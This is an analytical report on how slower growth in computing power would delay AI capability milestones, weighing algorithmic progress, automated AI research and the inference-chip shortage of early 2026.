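A more serious limitation is that the test can't check the second equation, because it deliberately holds algorithms fixed. With λ/β at 0.95, almost half of the predicted slowdown comes from fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress. The evidence for that half is mainly that two trends ran in parallel for six years, but many other things at the labs were growing then too. The paper's own estimate of algorithmic progress is also imprecise, at 3.5x a year with a 95% confidence interval of about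 2x to 37x.

### Why harder milestones slip further

The paper bases its dates on OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, R&D compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The paper projects that a model that completes one-week tasks half the time would arrive two years later than if the earlier trend in time horizons had continued. For one-month tasks, the date moves from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and the delay is seven years at 80% reliability.

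The delays differ because the slowdown affects only the progress still to be made when it begins, and harder milestones require more of that progress. For tasks of the same length, an 80% milestone comes later than the 50% milestone, so the slowdown delays it more.

Suppose a lab's best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. Suppose also that horizons double every four months, roughly the rate METR has measured since 2023. Reaching a horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would take about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If the lab's compute growth halved and horizon growth slowed in proportion, each doubling would take eight months and the same step would take about 27 months.

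| Milestone | Months at the old pace | Months at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks (40 hours), 50% reliability | 5 | 11 |
| One-month tasks (167 hours), 50% reliability | 13.5 | 27 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 23 | 46 |
| One-year tasks (2,000 hours), 50% reliability | 28 | 56 |

Halving compute growth therefore doubles the time a lab needs to reach each milestone. A company waiting for a model that can handle a week's work might barely notice the delay, but one that needs a model to do month-long work reliably would wait almost two extra years.

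Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that γ falls as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before. When Whitfill and his co-authors allowed for this, the curve fitted slightly better (R² of 0.972) and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The delay is longer because a lab needs more compute to reach the same milestone and has to add much of it after growth has slowed.

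They therefore treat their main forecasts as a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing. But a more flexible curve nearly always fits the data better, and the bend in the curve depends on a few models at the top of two families. The jump from two years to seven is better evidence that the dates are fragile than that the delay would be seven years.

### The dates are already out of date

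The forecasts rely on a spending plan that is more than a year old. Under that plan, compute growth holds up until about 2028, but OpenAI's more recent capacity forecast implies a drop from about 4x in 2026 to 2.9x in 2027. The paper also assumes that computing power per dollar will keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. Higher chip rental prices in early 2026 ran against that assumption, but a few months is too short a period to change the long-term trend.

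The starting point has moved even more. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One-month tasks are 3.8 doublings beyond that, so even at the old pace of 196 days per doubling, models would reach them in early 2028, about a year sooner than on the paper's trend line with no slowdown.

At 131 days per doubling, they would reach the milestone around June 2027. If the pace halved at the beginning of 2027, they would reach it around December, a delay of about half a year compared with the paper's four years. The delay would be shorter because most of the progress towards the milestone would come before the slowdown. The paper's dates can be wrong in this way even if its proportional relationship is right.

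### Capability sped up, but compute growth didn't

Up to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship had held, the 17x annual growth in time horizons since 2024 would have required compute to grow roughly 17x a year too. OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4x in 2024 and about 4x again in 2025.

Measurement error may account for part of the gap. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time since 2024, which was 109 days on the older set and 89 days on the newer one. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its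 abilities. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

However, other benchmarks also show faster progress. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump when they first appeared. Within the same few months, models began to use more compute when answering, and developers expanded reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes.

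RL could explain why capability growth sped up without faster growth in total compute. RL started as a small share of training compute, so labs could increase it much faster than the total. Once that share is large, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total. If this is the main explanation, the acceleration is temporary, and time horizons will eventually grow at a rate closer to that of compute.

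Training runs may also have grown unusually quickly for a short time. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump in results on agentic tasks in 2026 was a single data point and might have come from an increase in training compute that labs can't sustain. This explanation would fit the proportional relationship well, but evidence from inside one lab now counts against it.

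From August to October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, according to METR's findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

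Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Its statement about training compute doesn't exclude faster growth in compute for experiments, which would also speed up progress in Whitfill's equations.

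Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks reflect progress on real work. He finds that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If real work is the better measure, there may be much less acceleration to explain, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

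If the acceleration is real, a slowdown in compute should matter less than Whitfill and his co-authors calculated. Suppose compute still drives growth of 3.6x a year in time horizons, as it did on the long trend, and something else explains the rest of the 17x. Compute would then account for about 45% of the growth rate (ln 3.6 / ln 17), and halving its growth would slow time horizon growth by about 23%. The result is similar with METR's figures for Anthropic. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and only the old part depends on compute, halving compute growth slows progress by about 26%.

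Halving compute growth would probably slow capability gains by more than a quarter, because the newer sources of progress, RL and AI assistants that help with research, also use large amounts of compute. A reasonable range is between a quarter and a half, and the upper part of that range becomes more likely if the recent acceleration fades.

### What if research compute stopped growing?

A complete halt in compute growth is an extreme case, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on compute. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicts when AI systems will pass certain milestones. One of these is the "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all of the coding involved in AI development.

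Under one set of assumptions, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. In a run where experimental and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. The lab in that run keeps all its chips and continues its research, but takes about 12 years to do what would otherwise take three.

The developers also worked out by hand why the delay occurs. They assume that ten times as much experimental compute raises research output 2.5-fold, while extra staff add much less. At the growth rates they expect, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research output. If compute stops growing, research output therefore grows only 30% as fast, but algorithmic progress takes years to slow that much because the existing chips still produce useful experiments. Over the 12 years, algorithmic progress averages about half of what it would have been. Roughly the other half of all progress had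 come from larger training runs and stops completely, so overall progress falls to about a quarter of its former speed.

These proportions also give a rough estimate of the effect of halving compute growth. The contribution from larger training runs would fall by 50%, and the contribution from better algorithms would eventually fall by 35%, half of the 70% that depends on compute. Overall, progress would slow by a little over 40%, close to the 43% to 45% from Whitfill's equations with human staff included. The agreement is only weak confirmation of either estimate, because both depend on similar assumptions about how experiments lead to better algorithms.

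A later halt would delay the Automated Coder less. If compute instead stops growing at the start of 2029, the model has the Automated Coder arriving in March 2031, about a year late, because the lab has two more years of added compute by the time of the halt and is much closer to the goal. But the halt would still increase the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, from 1.3 years to four.

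The nine-year delay depends heavily on the model's other assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. The 21-year difference is larger than the effect of halting compute growth in 2027.

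METR's alternative model has eight parameters and already includes a slowdown. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, and annual growth then falls from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x by 2058. In the median run, AI systems still automate 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, partly because automation keeps adding to the labour available for research. Thomas Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, puts little weight on the exact date. He expects nearly any reasonable model to produce superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. As an example, he says progress could stall if compute and staff both grew more slowly, there were no breakthroughs in model design, and no one found a new way to turn spending into better performance.

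## Could better algorithms and automated research make up for less compute?

A lab short of new chips could still improve its models quickly if it found better ways to use the chips it had. AI systems could do a growing share of the research needed to find them. If each generation of models made the next one better at research, progress might accelerate without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues leave this possibility out of their equations.

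The hypothetical lab whose compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year doesn't need an explosion to keep its old pace. By those equations, its algorithms improve about 3.7x a year when compute quadruples each year and 1.9x when it doubles. Because its training runs also grow 2x a year instead of 4x, its algorithms would have to improve about 7.5x a year to make up the whole loss. In terms of growth rates, that is three times as fast as the equations predict for the slower path.

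### How easily can labour replace experiments?

Researchers think up new methods and write the code, but they need compute to test them. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a lab can use labour in place of compute, or the reverse. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A lab minimising its costs will double its compute per researcher if the elasticity is 1 and quadruple it if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0, compute per researcher will stay the same, because every researcher needs a fixed amount.

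The same number determines how much a large supply of AI researchers would help. Economists often describe the relationship with this formula:

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is labour, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. The halves mean that labour and compute matter equally at the start. The table shows what happens to research output when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

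| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No ceiling |

If the elasticity is below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the lab runs. An elasticity of 1 or more removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee an explosion, because research effort still has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

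*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The size of that response implies an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for AI researchers to substitute for experiments.

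The answer reverses if progress depends on the number of large experiments. A test on a small model may not show whether a method works on a very large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted inputs this way, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI researchers are useless without extra experiments.

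Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the results would not change, but a ratio that varied could distort both. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, which is an input to the second estimate, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

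### The argument that compute matters less than it seems

Researchers at Epoch AI lacked good data from AI labs, so they looked to other industries and cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, no amount of AI labour could make it more than five or six times as fast.

Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, describes as a rough note. Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster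 if all of a lab's researchers were as good as its best. He adds that firms find ways around a shortage when they have time to reorganise, and that fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

Davidson also doubts that labs need experiments close to the size of their leading models. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than before. He argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if such experiments were essential. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence about any one lab, because the leading labs have been increasing their share of the world's compute. Each of them may still be able to run as many large experiments as before, or nearly as many.

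Davidson says more efficient algorithms would also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that those algorithms make the leading models more capable too, so a lab that wants to experiment near the new frontier can't run more experiments than before. Who is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from ever smaller experiments.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at about 30x or higher. He finds a ceiling below 10x implausible because AI researchers could save a lot of compute by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. His view draws on conversations with AI researchers, not measurements.

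The ceiling also assumes that labour and compute matter equally at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute is given the other two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32x to about 8x. A lab that is already short of compute has less to gain from extra labour.

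Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without more hardware. For a less extreme outcome, Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) a chance of about 60% that software alone would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Their forecast starts after AI systems have completely taken over AI research, so it doesn't cover a lab that runs short of chips before then.

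### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Even many good ideas from AI researchers might help little if they worked only on larger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of those years. The innovations they tested together improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10. They estimate that others they didn't test would add less than another factor of 10.

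Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. In these tests, an older design needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the ratio was about 77 at the amounts of compute in use in 2017. The switch to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

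If new algorithms follow the same pattern, slower growth in training compute will slow algorithmic progress even if researchers produce new ideas as fast as before. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves capability only until it makes full use of the available compute. After that, capability can't grow unless compute does.

Studies disagree about this pattern. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported that gains hardly depended on scale, based on equations fitted to the results of published models. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which are better at isolating causes, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), so applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

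Past algorithms may also have favoured large training runs because labs expected their runs to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab facing a lasting shortage of compute would look for methods that work well on smaller runs, as university researchers already do. A frontier lab also has an advantage over a small one even when its compute stops growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if gains depend on scale, a new algorithm can add much more capability at a large compute budget than at a small one.

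### How fast do algorithms improve?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The highest in the table is from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The figures for Ho and for Gundlach and colleagues are taken from Cunningham and colleagues. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it is trained to perform tasks and follow instructions.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
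|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5x | Pretraining |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5x | Pretraining |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | All stages of training |
| Ho | 10x | All stages of training |

The estimates differ partly because those that cover only pretraining leave out reinforcement learning, which recent improvements in reasoning largely came from. Labs have also published little about their training compute since 2024, so researchers have to guess one of the main inputs to their estimates.

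Researchers usually count any improvement they can't attribute to training compute as algorithmic progress. Their estimates can therefore include the effect of better data, which labs may have to buy and can't necessarily keep improving at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues show that estimates also depend on the baseline, since progress can look exponential relative to one older algorithm and nonexistent relative to another.

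Labs achieved these gains while their compute for experiments was growing rapidly, so a high estimate doesn't mean that algorithms can replace compute. Suppose algorithms improved 10x a year while compute grew 4x, for a combined 40x. If the two are linked as in Whitfill's equations, slowing compute growth to 2x a year would cut algorithmic progress to about 3.2x (the square root of 10). To keep the combined growth at 40x, algorithms would have to improve 20x a year.

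### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems now do enough research for economists to start measuring the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong it must be for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

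return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 / 6.5).

The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which averages out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect per point to be increasing, and an average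 over more than a year can hide a recent rise.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research compute running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But in a METR experiment, AI agents ran out of easy ways to speed up the training of a small language model, and their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing results for longer.

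Feedback below the 15% threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, it is about 60% of the threshold, so each gain leads to a further gain 60% as large, and the total is 2.5 times the original gain (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …). METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast is roughly compatible with feedback of this strength that hasn't yet had its full effect. But such feedback only multiplies the progress that comes from new compute and staff, so if that progress halves, the total eventually halves too.

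*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) examines whether the feedback could become self-sustaining as AI systems take over more research tasks. Tadepalli sets two conditions for this. AI systems must learn new research tasks quickly enough that the work left to humans doesn't hold up progress. They must also come to need less compute to run, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips can support only a fixed amount of AI labour.

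He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than enough improvement to produce the next doubling. His estimate is 3.45 for learning new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency, where the estimates he combines range from about 1.1x to 3.2x a year.

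Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether AI labour can replace them. It also compares efficiency gains only with growth in research staff. If experimental compute tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and made up two-thirds of research inputs, his efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. Progress on fixed chips would then eventually slow.

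### How much of the loss could a lab recover?

In the basic equations of Whitfill and colleagues, the hypothetical lab's capability grows at half its former rate. Continued hiring would recover about a seventh of the loss. If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute were near zero, AI researchers would add nothing to that recovery, because they would have to wait for experiments.

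If the elasticity is between zero and 1, the gain from automated research eventually stops growing. Each year on the slower path, the lab's effective compute falls behind the 4x path by another factor of about 3.9. Under the same equations, research that runs five times as fast would eventually improve algorithms by an extra factor of 4.6, which would make up for about 14 months of the slowdown before the lab began to fall behind again.

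| Elasticity | Slowdown offset if compute is half of research inputs | Slowdown offset if compute is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 0.83 | 29 months | 17 months |

These are upper limits because they assume unlimited AI labour, and AI researchers also need chips to run on. If Davidson is right that an explosion is possible, the lab could recover the whole loss and more, but he considers that less likely than not. A full recovery is also possible under Tadepalli's results if experiments don't hold research back.

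The estimate from Cunningham and colleagues suggests that automated research could hide a slowdown without reversing it. If compute growth halved while feedback rose from nothing to half the threshold, the feedback would double the remaining progress, and the lab would keep its old pace. With the same AI researchers and 4x compute growth, the lab would have progressed twice as fast.

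## How does a shortage of compute limit the rollout of AI systems?

A lab runs its automated researchers on the same chips that serve its customers, and in early 2026 there weren't enough chips even for the customers. AI companies capped usage, closed products and moved heavy users to metered billing. Rollout depends on how many people and firms use AI systems and how heavily. A shortage affects heavy use first, because a programmer who relies on AI agents can use thousands of times as many tokens in a day as someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

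### From chips to tokens

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in memory, in a key-value cache. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the cache and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that calculating speed often limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, limits decode.

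Tokens are cheap mainly because many users share each reading of a model's weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example using Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. That reading produces one token if the rack is serving one user and 800 tokens if it is serving 800. Reading each user's own cache adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds.

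The savings stop when calculation becomes the slower part. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the time a rack needs to serve B users is roughly:

calculating: 1.5 ms × B

moving data: 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B

The rack can do both at the same time, so the slower task determines its speed. The two take equally long at about 869 users. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone's answers without increasing the number of tokens the rack produces per second. After comparing its calculations with 111 test runs on real hardware, Epoch AI estimated that one rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second.

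Long contexts, such as the files a coding agent reads, use far more of both resources. A prompt of 128,000 tokens fills a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack spends as long reading caches as reading weights with only 110 users, compared with about 1,800 users at 8,000 tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that at long context the cache limits output speed more than the size of the model does. Calculation also grows quickly, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons rises with the square of the prompt's length. When the prompt grows 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the same chips produce about one-fortieth as many output tokens.

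The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1x a year, faster than their total calculation speed, which is growing 3.4x, according to Epoch AI. Epoch therefore expects the number of tokens the world can produce to grow 3.4x a year, for a model of fixed size and requests of fixed length. Between 2012 and 2022, by contrast, Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at calculation but only 17 times as fast at fetching data, according to Ma and Patterson, though that comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic and AI models run on much shorter numbers.

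### When does demand overtake supply?

The supply estimate covers the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which together provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6 and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second. The chips could then produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for the longest.

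Epoch AI estimated demand from software engineers, today's heaviest users of AI. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Meta's employees average about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million daily users matched Meta's average, they would need roughly 200 million tokens a second. If they all spent Apple's full allowance, they would need 4 billion. The higher figure is potential demand, since few engineers have such a large allowance.

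The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been growing about 10x a year. If demand D grows at that rate and supply S grows by a factor of g, demand overtakes supply after

ln(S / D) / ln(10 / g) years

The table applies this formula to supply growth of 3.4x and 2x a year.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Supply (output tokens a second) | High demand, supply grows 3.4x | High demand, supply grows 2x | Low demand, supply grows 3.4x | Low demand, supply grows 2x |
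|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | Already short | Already short | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

For the longest requests, high demand is already eight times supply. Slower supply growth brings the other dates forward by about a third.

These dates are rough. The supply figure is for the end of 2025 and the demand figure is for spring 2026. At 3.4x growth, updating the supply figure would make each date nearly six months later. Counting the other 60% of the world's AI computing power would multiply supply by 2.5, if those chips were equally good at inference. But labs also need chips for research. Lennart Heim, an AI policy expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, cites reports that research and development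 take about 60% of compute. If that were true of all the world's chips, the corrections for the other chips and for research would cancel out.

The choice of model matters more. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is much larger. If developers want models that use five times as much compute per token, the 1.5-year margin for short requests disappears.

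Demand may also be growing more slowly than 10x. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) collects several lower estimates. Microsoft's service for businesses that build on AI models was processing tokens at a rate that implies growth of 2.9x a year. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, grew 4x to 6x. Goldman Sachs expects only about 2.2x a year until 2030. Tokens served can understate demand, since a chip shortage limits how many tokens customers can use, but the estimates vary too much to treat 10x as settled.

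| Demand growth per year | Supply grows 3.4x | Supply grows 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 5x | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.9x | Never | 4.3 years |

This table gives the time until demand overtakes supply, assuming short requests and high initial demand. If demand grows 10x a year, a shortage comes soon even if supply growth doesn't slow, and slower supply growth brings it forward by only six months. At 5x, slower supply growth brings the shortage forward by more than two years. At 2.9x, it causes a shortage that would otherwise never happen.

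### The shortage of early 2026

The shortage of early 2026 began while the leading labs' compute was still growing about fourfold a year. Demand had jumped, mainly because people started using agents for coding and other long tasks. Tokens processed through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. At that rate, they would grow roughly sevenfold in a year.

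Anthropic had the most visible trouble. Outages became common from mid-February, and its API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. That is about 23 hours of downtime. Software companies typically promise 99.99% availability, which would allow about 13 minutes. The software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model for its agents but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages.

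In late March, Anthropic tightened usage limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Some subscribers reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. The company also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI, which had more compute, took advantage by promising to double its own limits. But OpenAI was also short of compute, and it announced the closure of Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free chips for coding and business products.

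The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that other companies changed their pricing or usage limits in March and April. OpenAI began billing businesses for its coding tool by the token instead of by the message. Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas and sold extra usage at API prices. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, citing rapid growth and intensive use.

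Flat-rate plans became unsustainable because the cost of serving a customer rises with use. According to Heim, someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of ordinary office software costs little more than a light one. He thought the labs preferred usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access. Subscribers therefore mostly got less for the same fee, while businesses that paid by the token paid more as they used more.

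Companies that rented chips paid more. The hourly price of a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08. Part of that rise was a recovery from an earlier fall. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on rental prices, reports that the price of one Blackwell chip, the B200, fell about 23% below its January level during the first quarter. If $2.75 was the low point, the April price of $4.08 was only about 14% above January's. CoreWeave had already raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and started asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

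Anthropic's caution about buying compute contributed to the shortage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too much could bankrupt the company, and according to Axios, he signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. The episode shows how companies ration compute when it falls behind demand, but it is an imperfect test of slower compute growth because the cause was a surge in use that Anthropic hadn't bought enough capacity for.

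### Did the shortage ease?

The shortage eased for Anthropic's subscribers within about six weeks. The company announced on 6 May that it had leased Colossus 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the capacity would arrive within the month. That day, the company doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying users and removed the peak-hour restriction for individual subscribers. Anthropic could do this quickly because the site was already running. If the world's compute grew more slowly, labs would find fewer such sites to rent.

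Compute remained scarce in the wider market. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it couldn't supply enough capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. In October, *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times) reported that cloud companies often wanted multi-year contracts, with as much as 30% paid up front. Some startups needed guarantors. Anthropic had asked Meta for chips earlier in the year, but Meta had decided not to provide them for the time being.

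Part of this apparent demand came from fear of the shortage. Some companies signed contracts for more capacity than they needed because they weren't sure they could get it later. Others expected a surge of customers that never came and had to resell the chips. Hoarding makes a shortage worse, but it also allows prices to fall quickly once buyers feel confident about supply.

GPU rental prices were still far above January's level in October, with the B200 up about 120% according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX has since cut its prices for smaller customers by 20% to 35%, and that Anthropic wasn't renewing a lease on about 50,000 older chips. SpaceX has new chips arriving next year and wants to fill its short-term leases first, so the cuts may reflect its own plans more than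 the state of the whole market.

### Getting more from the same chips

A lab that can't get more chips can get more output from the ones it has. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chips then read the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each token. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Labs can also spread the load over the day. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours and, during the shortage, temporarily doubled customers' usage limits at off-peak times.

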